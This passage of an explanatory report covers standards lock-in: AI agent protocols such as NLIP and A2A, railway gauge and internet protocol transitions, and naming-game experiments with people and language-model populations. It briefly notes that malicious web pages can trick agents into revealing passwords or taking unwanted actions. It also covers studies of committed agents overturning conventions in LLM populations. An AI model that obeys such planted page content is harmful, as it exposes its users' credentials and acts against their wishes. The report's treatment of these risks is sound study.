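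### Silent errors and a new kind of lock-in

Marro and Torr acknowledge several risks. An agent may invent a correspondence between two fields or leave out an important one, making the data wrong without anyone noticing. A small change to a web page can break a connection in ways that are hard to trace. Malicious pages can trick an agent into revealing passwords or taking actions its user didn't want. People who only supervise an automatic process also become worse at stepping in when it fails.

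The harm from silent errors depends on the stakes. In the A/B game, a user of A who meets a user of B earns 1 without a translator and 5 with a correct translation. If a silent error loses the user 95, the translator is worth using only if it makes such errors in fewer than 4% of these meetings. If the loss is 995, the limit is 0.4%. The same agent could therefore be an excellent translator for restaurant bookings and a poor one for bank transfers. A visible failure is much less serious, since the two sides can try again or give up.

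Marro and Torr propose three layers of protection. A signed document would state what each agent may do, a program would check every action against that document before the agent takes it, and another system would stop or reverse anything that got through. They consider the second layer the hardest because the checks must be fast and not keep interrupting the user with false alarms.

Marro and Torr also worry that lock-in will reappear among agents. A company whose agents connect millions of people to other services could demand favourable terms from those services, or steer users towards its commercial partners. Users could then easily switch shops or banks, but not agents. Marro and Torr see a need for shared standards even when translation is easy, and they recommend open-source agents, adapters between MCP and A2A, and joint work on common protocols in standards bodies.

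### A standard for plain language

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) makes translation part of the standard. Ecma International, the body that standardised JavaScript, approved it in December 2025. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) explains that most protocols prescribe the exact structure of the data, so a change at one end can break the connection. NLIP requires little more than that a message state its format, such as text, and its subformat, such as English, before giving the content. Each side then uses its own AI model to translate the content into the form its software needs.

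An NLIP agent can also serve as a gateway that accepts plain-language requests from outside and uses MCP internally to operate the necessary tools. An organisation can therefore adopt NLIP without replacing its existing systems, much as a city could take AC power and keep its DC motors.

Xing and colleagues warn that meaning can drift when messages pass between fields that use words differently. They suggest adding structured data, labels and references to shared vocabularies. For example, a taxi request might label one address as the pick-up point and another as the destination. These additions should reduce errors, but both sides have to interpret them in the same way. Each addition therefore requires some of the agreement that plain language was supposed to make unnecessary.

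Xing and colleagues also compared the speed of NLIP and A2A by having three agents handle a customer-support request. On the part of the task that involved light coordination, the delay with A2A's software kit was 8.4 to 9.6 times as long as with NLIP on two computers, and about four times as long on a faster one. Most of the difference came from the time A2A took to open connections. When the software reused open connections, the delay with A2A was 2.75 times as long as with NLIP on one machine and 1.27 times as long on a faster one.

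These figures are weak evidence of which protocol is faster in practice. NLIP's own developers took part in the tests, which measured only how messages were created and delivered. The measurements exclude the time the AI models take to interpret messages, and NLIP depends most on that step. The tests also did not measure how often the agents misunderstood one another, which matters more for a protocol based on plain language.

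There is little evidence of adoption yet. AG2, a popular toolkit for building agents, added support for NLIP in April 2026. Xing and colleagues note that AG2 had more than a million downloads in March, but that figure indicates how many developers could easily try NLIP, not how many use it.

### Translating a message and reproducing a guarantee

A motor in Buffalo ran equally well on DC from a rotary converter or a local generator, and anyone could check the output with a meter. Similarly, a message translated between protocols is often just as good as the original. If an agent asks for a table for four at eight o'clock, the number of formats the request passes through doesn't matter as long as the restaurant sets the right table.

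A promise is different, because its value depends on what backs it. Suppose a buyer's agent uses a system in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, and the seller's agent uses a system with no such arrangement. A translator can accurately convey the message that the payment is secure. But unless someone the seller's system recognises is holding the money, the seller has only the buyer's word for it.

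Digital signatures have the same limitation. A signature proves that a particular person approved an exact sequence of characters. If an adapter rewrites the message in another format, the old signature no longer matches. The adapter can sign the new version itself, but the recipient has proof only of what the adapter sent. The signed permissions that Marro and Torr recommend would no longer prove a person's approval if an agent translated them.

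The problem is most serious for cooperation protocols, because their conditional commitments depend on such guarantees. In a program game, some cooperative programs reject any counterpart not written in the required form, so an adapter can describe a player's code accurately and still fail the other side's test.

An intermediary can sometimes supply the missing guarantee by taking on the risk itself, as a bank does when it promises to pay a foreign seller on a customer's behalf. An agent company could do the same by holding deposits or compensating anyone harmed by a bad translation. Both sides would then have to trust that company, and the more agreements it guaranteed, the harder it would be for either to replace it.

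## Replacing a standard in use: railways and internet protocols

Converters let people put off leaving a standard, but sometimes they have to replace one they still depend on. They can all switch on the same date, run the old and new standards side by side for years, or keep the old one and add a layer on top that supplies what it lacks. American railways and the internet's protocols provide examples of all three. Railways in the US South changed the width of 13,000 miles of track in 36 hours. The internet has spent 28 years moving to a new kind of address and is about halfway there.

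### The gauge change of 1886

The first American railways served local needs, and each company's chief engineer chose the gauge, which is the distance between the rails. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890*, counts nine gauge regions by the 1860s. By the early 1880s nearly all railways outside the South used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, while most Southern track had a gauge of 5 feet.

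Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, describes the converter used where the two gauges met. A steam hoist lifted each car while workers swapped the wheeled frame underneath. This took a few minutes for a single car but much longer for a full train. The mismatched cars then had to run slowly, damaged the track and sometimes risked tipping over on curves. One southern railway spent $33,355, or 21% of its net income, on these exchanges in 1885.

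A railway could not eliminate the break in gauge by converting alone. If a border line converted, the break would only move to the other end of that line, and if an interior line converted, its traffic would face a second break. The table illustrates Gross's model with invented numbers. Converting costs each railway 10, and each cell lists the border railway's net gain first, then the interior railway's.

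| | Interior railway keeps 5 feet | Interior railway converts |
|---|---|---|
| Border railway keeps 5 feet | 0 and 0 | −3 and −13 |
| Border railway converts | −4 and 0 | 5 and 2 |

As in the A/B game, neither railway gains by converting alone, though both gain by converting together.

A cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, organised the conversion. Carriers had formed it in 1875 to stop price wars, and it included nearly all the major carriers in the region. Its member railways agreed in July 1885 to convert and fixed the date in February 1886. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which matched an important northern connection and was close enough to the standard for trains to run on both. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May 1886, and crews moved one rail three inches inwards along every line. Trains were running again by midday on 1 June. The share of southern track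 compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

Gross estimated that the change cost at least $1.2 million. Converting cost the railway with the $33,355 bill about 1.6 times its annual exchange costs, so it could recover the money in less than two years, even without counting the delays it avoided.

The cartel also gave its members a reason to pay for conversion. Competing railways would have cut prices until customers received all the savings, leaving nothing to cover the cost. The cartel kept prices almost unchanged. The railways' share of freight on shorter routes rose from 40% to 56%, at the expense of steamships, but total shipments there did not grow measurably faster than on longer routes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have gone to the railways. The cartel may only have hastened the change, since two large lines had already converted on their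 own in 1881 and 1885, and Gross accepts that others might eventually have followed.

Southern railways may have given up a slightly better gauge to join a much larger network. Gross reports that experts tend to prefer gauges wider than the standard one for their speed, stability and capacity. The case is therefore good evidence that users can escape incompatibility, but little evidence about whether they can escape an inferior design.

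### Switching off NCP

The ARPANET, a research network that the US Defense Department opened in 1969, changed protocols in a similar way. Its first protocol, the Network Control Program (NCP), worked only within a single network. The department was also building radio and satellite networks, and TCP/IP could connect them all.

Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, recalls in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (2009) that he spent almost five years getting people to write versions of it for as many operating systems as possible before he pushed for a compulsory change. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP transition plan*, set the date for the change at 1 January 1983 and expected the number of host computers to grow from about 200 to 250 by then.

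During 1982 a host could run NCP, TCP/IP or both, and relay machines connected hosts that had no protocol in common. Postel measured the possible load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. An even split of 200 hosts between the two protocols would have given 100 × 100 = 10,000. Postel expected most hosts to run both protocols for a time, so he predicted a peak of only 85 × 45 = 3,825.

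The Defense Department could enforce the deadline because it controlled the switches that carried every message. An organisation that kept NCP on its own computer could not make the network carry its messages. According to btw.media's *the flag day that changed authority governance after tcp ip cutover*, operators made the switches reject NCP traffic for four hours in October 1982 and announced two longer trials for November and December.

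Many hosts were still not ready. In *Who Talks TCP?*, Smallberg (1982) tested 315 addresses on 7 December and found that only 83 accepted a remote login over TCP. Of the 130 listed as offering this service, 64 accepted. Smallberg (1983) repeated the survey on 22 February 1983, again under the title *Who Talks TCP?*, and found that 181 of 234 accepted. Some of the machines that failed were probably just switched off. Officials let 44 addresses keep NCP temporarily, 25 of them until 1 February, and the University of Delaware ran a relay for mail between the two protocols.

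InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* puts the ARPANET at about 400 hosts in 1983 and argues that today's internet is far too large for such a switch. Control matters at least as much as size. Nobody now runs all the equipment that carries internet traffic, so nobody could block an old protocol everywhere.

### How TCP/IP beat OSI

TCP/IP's main rival in the 1980s, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), had much more powerful supporters. OSI was a family of network standards that the International Organization for Standardization began developing in 1977. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) lists IBM, Digital Equipment and Honeywell among OSI's backers, along with the European Economic Community and governments in Europe, North America and Asia. The US Defense Department, which had funded TCP/IP, accepted a recommendation in 1985 to move to OSI. In 1988 the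 Commerce Department ordered government agencies to require OSI in all the computers they bought after August 1990. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every other government opposed the internet's protocols as a non-standard American technology.

Users chose TCP/IP even though governments insisted on OSI. In *The Battle Between Standards*, Maathuis and Smit cite a survey of multinational companies in which OSI's share of network traffic rose from 2% in 1989 to an estimated 4% in 1991, while TCP/IP's rose from 15% to 18%. By 1994 governments had stopped insisting on OSI.

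The simplest explanation is that TCP/IP worked and OSI mostly did not yet exist. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols, required proposals to come with working software, while OSI's committees tried to complete their specifications first. By the early 1990s, as Bucknall and colleagues note, many of those committees were organising their own work by email over TCP/IP.

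OSI was late largely because its rules let any interested party take part in the design. Telephone companies wanted the network to set up a connection before sending any data, as in a phone call, while many computer researchers wanted it to send each packet of data independently. The committees included both options. The part of OSI that managed transmission between computers had five versions, and a trade magazine reported in 1987 that testing one such protocol completely would take 100 million scenarios. Some manufacturers left out features to save money, which made their products less compatible.

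Public money also helped TCP/IP. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the Berkeley version of Unix that many universities used. From 1985 the National Science Foundation required universities to use TCP/IP if it paid for their internet connection. TCP/IP's specifications were also free, whereas companies had to buy OSI's one copy at a time. The US government acted much like a sponsor in Katz and Shapiro's model, except that it did not need to earn its money back. TCP/IP's victory was therefore not simply the market defeating governments.

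The government's orders had very different effects. The ARPANET deadline came after years of work on software that hosts could install, while the order to buy OSI came when few OSI products were available.

TCP/IP also had more users. Noel Chiappa, who took part in these events, thinks accounts of OSI's failure pay too much attention to its committees. *OSI* (Chiappa, 2013) describes the internet's head start in users as "really a Big Deal" because of the network effect. In 1994 the US standards agency NIST suggested that the result might have been different if competitively priced OSI products had been widely available earlier. The internet had only about 200,000 computers in 1990, compared with several million four years later, so OSI could still have overtaken the leader, as VHS did, by winning most of the new users if its products had been ready. Its delays gave TCP/IP time to build an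 installed base, and the rapid growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 made that base too large to challenge.

These explanations may not fit every part of OSI. Jakobs argues in *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?* that two popular explanations for the internet's victory do not account for the failure of OSI's email standard.

Maathuis and Smit examined whether the adoption of TCP/IP over OSI was third-degree path dependence, the avoidable kind in Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme, by comparing what experts wrote in technical magazines at the time. Some experts preferred OSI's file transfer and security, but on most points the comparison favoured TCP/IP, which was cheaper, simpler and available. Maathuis and Smit found no evidence of an avoidable error. One weakness of their method is that it credits TCP/IP with the large number of people who already knew how to use it, an advantage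 that came from its installed base rather than its design. Their conclusion is probably still right, because nobody had turned down a finished and better OSI.

### IPv6 and the cost of going first

By the early 1990s, engineers could see that TCP/IP had a limited supply of addresses, because the 32-bit addresses of the version called IPv4 allow only about 4.3 billion. In 1992 some of the internet's leaders recommended considering a protocol from OSI as the replacement, and the engineers revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who served on the IETF's steering group at the time, disputes this account. He thought that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being selected, and that the engineers were angry because the leaders chose it before the community had finished comparing the candidates.

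The internet community wrote its own replacement, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses, and standardised it in 1998. According to Russell, IPv6 carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013. By April 2026, around half of Google's users were connecting over it (Michaelson 2026, *Google hits 50% IPv6*). Brazil reached 60% of users that October (Telecompaper, *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*).

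Other measures give lower figures. *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (Gong, 2026) reports that 77% of China's internet users had IPv6 at the end of 2025, but that IPv6 carried only 35% of the country's traffic in June 2026. A connection uses IPv6 only if both ends support it, and many websites do not. W3Techs' *IPv6 popularity broken down by Ranking* puts IPv6 support at 31.5% of all websites and 44.0% of the top million. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that more than half of the website hosts it covers are available over IPv6, but that this depends heavily on a few large companies.

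The main reason for the delay is that IPv6 is not compatible with IPv4. A machine that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so almost everyone who adopts IPv6 also has to keep IPv4. Suppose a website earns $1,000 a year from its visitors, IPv4 costs $80 to run, and IPv6 costs $50. Every visitor can use IPv4, and some can also use IPv6.

| The site runs | Profit if 50% of visitors have IPv6 | Profit if 98% have it |
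|---|---|---|
| IPv4 only | $920 | $920 |
| Both | $870 | $870 |
| IPv6 only | $450 | $930 |

The site does best with IPv4 alone until more than 97% of its visitors have IPv6. Running both is never the most profitable choice, yet the internet cannot change gradually unless many sites run both. Unlike the adapter in the A/B game, IPv6 brings the site no immediate gain in visitors or in revenue from existing ones, because everyone still has IPv4.

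A shortage of IPv4 addresses changes the calculation. If IPv4 cost the site $300 a year, running IPv6 alone would become the best choice once 75% of visitors had IPv6. Shortages now affect AI companies too. Mitchell (2026), in *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine*, explains that large AI clusters can run out of private IPv4 addresses before they run out of computing power or electricity. In November 2026 Google began letting customers run such clusters on IPv6 alone, with converters to reach services that have only IPv4.

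Converters also make it easier to keep using an old standard. Many devices can share one public IPv4 address, which is inconvenient in some ways but reduces the pressure to move to IPv6. Countries can counteract this within their own territory through coordinated effort, though they cannot switch off IPv4 for the rest of the world. Telecompaper credits Brazil's progress to two decades of coordinated investment, policy and training, and China issued a plan in July 2026 to develop and extend IPv6 up to 2030.

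### Adding security on top

The internet's protocols also lacked protection against attackers, but engineers could add it without replacing what people already used. Web pages originally travelled over HTTP without encryption, so someone on the route could read or alter them. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted connection. Browsers can use both, so a website can add HTTPS without losing visitors.

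Even so, the change took about two decades. The IETF standardised HTTPS in 2000, but for years websites used it mainly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. Half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default in 2017, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all. To use HTTPS, a website needed a certificate to prove its identity, and certificates cost money and were difficult to install. Eavesdropping, meanwhile, mostly harmed visitors rather than the website's owner.

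Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread:

- The Let's Encrypt project made certificates cheaper and simpler to obtain, which removed much of the cost.
- Browsers began to warn people about insecure websites. Owners who did nothing now risked frightening their visitors away.
- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, whether or not each agency expected to benefit.

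These changes came within a few years of each other, so the history does not show which mattered most. None of them required all websites to switch at the same time, and only a few companies had to decide to add the browser warnings.

Two other security layers have spread less easily. The domain name system translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address, and DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can detect a forged answer. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) protects routing. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and RPKI lets the holder of an address state which network may announce it. The table uses the adoption figures from Bucknall and colleagues.

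| Layer | Specified | Adoption | Whom one adopter protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | Widespread, after 2017 | Everyone who visits the site over HTTPS |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Below 10% | Users whose provider checks signatures |
| RPKI | 2012 | About 50%, only recently | Traffic through networks that check announcements |

Signing domains and checking their signatures each achieve little unless the other is widespread. A mistake can also make a working website unreachable. *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026), a report by the internet company Cloudflare, lists faulty DNSSEC signatures in Germany among the notable disruptions of the second quarter of 2026. A domain owner who has never suffered a forged DNS answer may reasonably worry more about such an error than about an attack.

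### A worse design or a missing part

The internet's early users did not choose an insecure protocol over a secure one, although people often describe its weak security as lock-in to a bad standard. The ARPANET connected a small community of researchers who trusted one another, and some of them thought that strong defences would be futile and would harm the free exchange of information. That view became much harder to justify in November 1988, when a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Around the same time, the researcher Steve Bellovin pointed out that TCP/IP had no way to check a sender's stated address, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted machine. OSI was not a ready alternative, because products with its security features were only starting to appear in 1994.

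People have to leave the installed base to escape a worse design, but they can add a missing part to it one user at a time. Adding the part gradually is easier to start but also easier to postpone, because the old version still works. It can also be hard to finish, and systems that keep supporting the insecure version for older users may give attackers a way around the new protection.

The total cost of adding security late is uncertain. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Love Bug, Code Red and Mydoom, which cost billions of dollars to combat, and warn that MCP could build up a similar security debt. But the Love Bug spread through an email attachment that people opened, and encrypting the connection would not have stopped it, so only part of those billions can be attributed to leaving security out of the protocols.

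### Which cases were harmful lock-in?

Before 1886, the southern gauge met four of the five conditions for harmful lock-in. Network effects were strong, the standard gauge was better for trade with the North, the gains from switching exceeded the cost, and converters between the gauges worked poorly. The lock-in ended when the cartel coordinated the change. NCP was in a similar position until the Defense Department used its control of the network to require a switch, although the relays that served as converters were adequate for a short transition.

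TCP/IP's victory over OSI does not qualify as lock-in because users had no finished and clearly better alternative. HTTPS does not qualify either, because websites could add it without losing contact with anyone, although the two decades of delay did real harm. DNSSEC and RPKI are also not cases of lock-in, since early adopters gain little but can stay on the network. It is also unclear whether DNSSEC's benefits to most domain owners exceed its costs and risks.

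IPv4 comes closest. Its network effect covers the whole internet, engineers have known for three decades that it has too few addresses, and nobody can organise a worldwide move. It is less certain that IPv4 meets the other two conditions. Nobody has shown that an earlier switch would have saved more than it cost, and address sharing has let the internet keep growing. The slow rise of IPv6 to about half of users suggests a long and possibly expensive delay, but not permanent lock-in.

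## Experiments on how groups change a convention

Experimenters can decide in advance which of two options is better, give the worse one a head start, and repeat the contest with new groups. Historians cannot repeat contests such as the one between keyboard layouts in the 1880s, and they often disagree about which standard was better. The first experiments used human volunteers, and researchers have since run similar ones on language models.

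### A worse platform with a head start

David argued that QWERTY's head start led people to expect it to prevail, and that this expectation was self-fulfilling. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested whether expectations can keep a worse option in place. According to a summary by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), 80 participants in groups of four chose which of two platforms to join. Each market lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five periods. In the other ten, participants could choose either.

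Each group had two pairs of opposite types, like two buyers and two sellers. Players earned more when they shared a platform with the opposite type and slightly less when they shared it with their own. After the platforms' fees, one version of the game paid each player as follows:

| Where the players are | A (better) pays | B (worse) pays |
|---|---|---|
| All four on one platform | 9 | 7 |
| One buyer and one seller on each | 7 | 5 |
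| A player alone on a platform | 1 | 1 |

A player who was the only one to leave B would fall from 7 to 1, so this game has the same kind of trap as the A/B game. Yet in 60 markets, no group got stuck on the worse platform. When the better platform arrived second and charged a higher fee, it took four periods to reach 90% of the market. When the worse platform arrived second, it drew some curious players for about two periods and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that lock-in is more a theorists' worry than a real danger in markets.

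The payoffs suggest a narrower conclusion, because this trap was easy to escape. A buyer and a seller who moved to A together would still earn 7 each. The pair left behind would drop to 5, which would give them a good reason to follow. Even a player who moved alone and lost 6 in one period would recover the loss within three periods if the others then followed.

The head start was also weak. Players spent five periods on the worse platform, but they bought no equipment for it, learned no skills, and could all leave at the same moment for free. The experiment is therefore good evidence that expectations alone seldom preserve a worse standard in a small group, but it did not test the effect of an installed base. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, took the results as a reason to abandon the theory, except perhaps for languages, where switching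 is truly difficult.

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students, who earned about 200 kroner each. With the original payoffs, the better platform's share averaged 97% in the last market of each session. They then raised one payoff in each version of the game. In the version above, a player on B with both members of the opposite type and no competitor now earned 19 instead of 8. This did not change which platform was a player's best choice, given what the others chose, so in theory it should have made little difference, but the better platform's average share fell to 36%.

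The students seem to have repeated whatever had paid well before. A student who had once been the only seller on B, with two buyers, had earned more than twice the payoff on A when everyone used it. Heggedal and Helland compare this payoff to a monopolist's high profits. The groups mostly failed to settle on either platform, so they did not lock in to the worse one. From one period to the next, 27% of the students changed platform, compared with 4% under the original payoffs.

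The head start also had a small effect in this experiment. Students were about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had come first. With the original payoffs, the difference was about 9 points, though that estimate is less certain.

*Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that markets tip to the more efficient platform when the platforms differ mainly in quality, even if theory allows both to survive. Heggedal and Helland point out that people often miss the best outcome in other laboratory games, such as the stag hunt, where a joint project has a high payoff only if the others join too. How easily a group escapes a worse option therefore depends on the exact payoffs, and experiments with one set of payoffs cannot establish that people always escape.

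### How a minority replaces a name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied a case in which the old and new conventions are equally good but some people insist on the new one. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members at random, showed them a photograph of a face and asked them to type a name for it. Partners gained 10 cents each if they typed the same name and lost 10 cents each if they didn't. They then saw each other's answers, but not who their partner was or what the rest of the group was choosing.

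Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then entered a different name, such as Mary, in every round. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the members and failed each time. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

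Ten groups are a small sample, and none had a minority between 21% and 25%. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their simulations, a minority of less than 10% was enough if people valued the new convention twice as much as the old one. When people had a long memory and considered their last 100 encounters, the minority had to reach about 40%.

The confederates did not care about their earnings. In a group where a quarter of the members used the new name, an ordinary participant who behaved like them would have matched about one partner in four and lost about 5 cents a round, while users of the old name gained about 5 cents. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that going first often leaves people worse off, even when they share good reasons to change. A committed minority therefore needs members with strong convictions or a sponsor who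 covers their losses.

### Why the results differ

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports that Andreoni and colleagues showed in controlled experiments in 2021 that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point. For example, suppose that in the A/B game two users of A earn a each, two users of B earn b each, and a mismatched pair earn m each. A person who knows everyone's choices gains by switching to B once B's share exceeds (a − m)/[(a − m) + (b − m)].

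| Case | Match on A | Match on B | Mismatch | Share of B needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original A/B game | 3 | 5 | 1 | 33% |
| Larger gain from B | 3 | 9 | 1 | 20% |
| Costlier mismatch | 3 | 5 | −5 | 44% |
| Centola's names, in cents | 10 | 10 | −10 | 50% |

Groups change a convention more easily when the new one offers a larger gain, and less easily when a mismatch carries a larger penalty. This explains part of the difference between the experiments with people. Hossain and Morgan's players could gain from the better platform, and two of them could move together without loss. Centola's participants had nothing to gain from the new name itself, and they lost 10 cents for each mismatch instead of gaining 10 cents for a match.

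But a quarter of the group was enough in Centola's experiments, while the formula predicts that the minority would need half. This is probably because participants did not know how many people used each name and had to judge from their own recent encounters. Centola and colleagues found that a simple rule, in which people choose the name they have seen most often in their last 12 encounters, predicted about 80% of the choices. The chance that the new name accounts for at least seven of someone's last 12 encounters is 0.4% if 20% of the group uses it and 1.4% if 25% do. Each person who mistakes the new name for the more common one starts using it, which makes others more likely to make the same mistake.

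Information can help or hinder a change. Heggedal and Helland read the instructions aloud so that all the students knew the payoffs and knew that the others did too, which makes it easier to expect others to choose the better platform. The groups of four also stayed together throughout a market, and players could usually work out from their own payoffs what the other three had done. Centola's minorities benefited because participants could not see what the whole group was doing. If they had seen that three-quarters of it still used the old name, they would have had no reason to switch.

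How long a committed group persists can also affect whether it changes a convention. Shymanski and colleagues simulated agents on networks who copy the majority of their neighbours, and added committed agents who move around the network. In many versions, the committed agents eventually converted everyone, and they did so sooner if they moved more often. These agents never gave up, but real campaigners may run out of money or patience before they succeed.

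### Language models that agree on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people in a naming game with language models. A typical population had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and ten letters to use as names. Each encounter had four steps:

1. A program chose two agents at random.
2. Each agent received the rules, the ten letters in a random order and a record of its last five encounters. The record gave its own choices, its partners' choices and the points it had won or lost.
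3. Each agent chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not.
4. The program added the result to each agent's record and deleted the oldest entry if the record was full.

The instructions described a two-player game and never mentioned a wider population, but whole populations came to use a single letter. Populations of three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, while those of the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

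The agents' behaviour after each encounter explains how agreement spread. In a simpler game with two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a successful first encounter and changed it 97.3% of the time after a failure. Early on, several letters were about equally common, but once one became more common than the others, it produced more matches, so agents kept it and it soon displaced the rest.

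### A bias that no single agent shows

Some letters won far more often than others, whereas equally attractive letters would each have won about equally often. This was partly because individual agents preferred certain letters. When the whole alphabet was available, for example, agents overwhelmingly started with A, and their populations always settled on it. But populations also favoured particular letters when the agents had shown no preference in their first choice.

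Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in the two-letter game, where Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M. With no memory, the agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Their choices were still balanced overall in the second encounter, but by the third they chose M about 56% of the time.

The difference came from how the model treated mirror-image histories. An agent that first played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M 85% of the time in its next encounter. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped should have chosen Q 85% of the time, but did so only 45% of the time. The model had no preference between the letters until it had a mixed history. Its slight preference for M then put more M into other agents' memories, and the process reinforced itself until M became the convention.

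A developer who tests one agent at a time could easily miss this kind of bias. As in the light-bulb game, the developer has to test agents together, and even a conversation between two agents may be too short to reveal collective bias.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The smallest committed share that could overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%. One committed agent among 48 was enough in a Llama 3 population, while Llama 2 populations abandoned the letter they favoured only when two-thirds of their agents were committed to the alternative. In Llama 3.1 populations, agreement on the less favoured letter collapsed without any committed agents.

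Differences between the tests explain part of this range. The Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters and the others five, and in Centola's simulations a shorter memory makes a convention easier to overturn. But the direction of change also mattered greatly, even within a single model. A population moved readily towards the letter it already tended to favour and resisted moving away from it. AI populations therefore have no single tipping point comparable to the 25% in Centola's groups.

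These four models date from 2023 and 2024. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested four others, including a DeepSeek reasoning model, with words for emotions, colours and shapes as well as letters. It found the same asymmetry. In one DeepSeek case, committed agents making up 3% of the population were enough to replace one convention with another, while the reverse change required 63%. The share required also varied with population size before levelling off in large populations, so results from 24 agents may not hold for thousands.

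The asymmetry makes a population more vulnerable than a direct test would suggest. A population that resists one challenger may yield to another, and may then be easier to move to the first challenger's choice. But fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate convention required less total commitment than the direct change. Flint and colleagues conclude that a safety assessment needs to consider the alternatives available to a population, not only its resistance to one direct attack. They add that the same process might help a population leave a harmful convention in stages.

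In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models that could run on a single consumer graphics card. The only finding about these artificial societies that he considered robust was that they form conventions.

Bin Tareaf also cautioned that the agents may need little negotiation to agree, either because they share a preference for certain names or because their training data describes earlier experiments. When he gave each agent the list of names in a different order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. This objection applies less to the results of Ashery and colleagues, who randomised the order from the start and found similar biases with meaningless strings of characters.

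All the models that Ashery, Flint and their colleagues tested are well behind today's best. The newer experiments show that tipping and collective bias are not limited to one old model, but the exact percentages are poor predictors of how current agents behave.

### Mixed populations and networks

Agents from different developers often run on different models, which may not be equally influential. In naming games that mixed models from seven families, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's convention took over. Language models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and larger models do this more consistently, so they adopt another model's convention less often. A company with the strongest model might therefore spread its conventions without trying to, even if those conventions are no better than anyone else's.

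The pattern of contacts between agents also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Instead of running the models each time, they used an earlier study's records of how four models, including GPT-4o, respond to every possible memory in a two-word game. In some populations any two agents could meet, while in others each agent had a fixed set of partners.

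Agents on sparse networks took up to twelve times as long to agree, and occasionally they settled on a different word. When 100,000 GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", "she" won every run if any two agents could meet, but "he" won every run if each agent had only four fixed partners. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, however, the same word won most runs on every network.

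The position of the committed agents had a much larger effect. On the most uneven network, where a few agents had very many partners, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they were the best connected, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were the least connected. For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in populations where everyone could meet.

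This fits Farrell and Klemperer's conclusion that markets with a very large participant are less likely to get locked in. A marketplace or assistant that deals with thousands of other agents could help spread a worse convention as easily as a better one.

### What naming games leave out

Naming games usually offer options of equal value, so they can show how a population moves from one convention to another but cannot test for excess inertia. Centola's simulations and the platform experiments suggest that a real advantage makes change easier if people recognise it.

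Changing a name also carries no penalty apart from a few mismatches. Suppose an agent in Ashery's game knew the share of the population using each letter and lost 1,000 points for changing. Without that penalty, it would gain by changing once half the population had done so. With the penalty and 20 encounters left to recover the loss, it would wait until two-thirds had changed. With 100 encounters left, it would wait only until 53% had. A business that has built its software around one protocol faces a similar calculation, and the cost of changing may include new contracts and security checks as well as programming.

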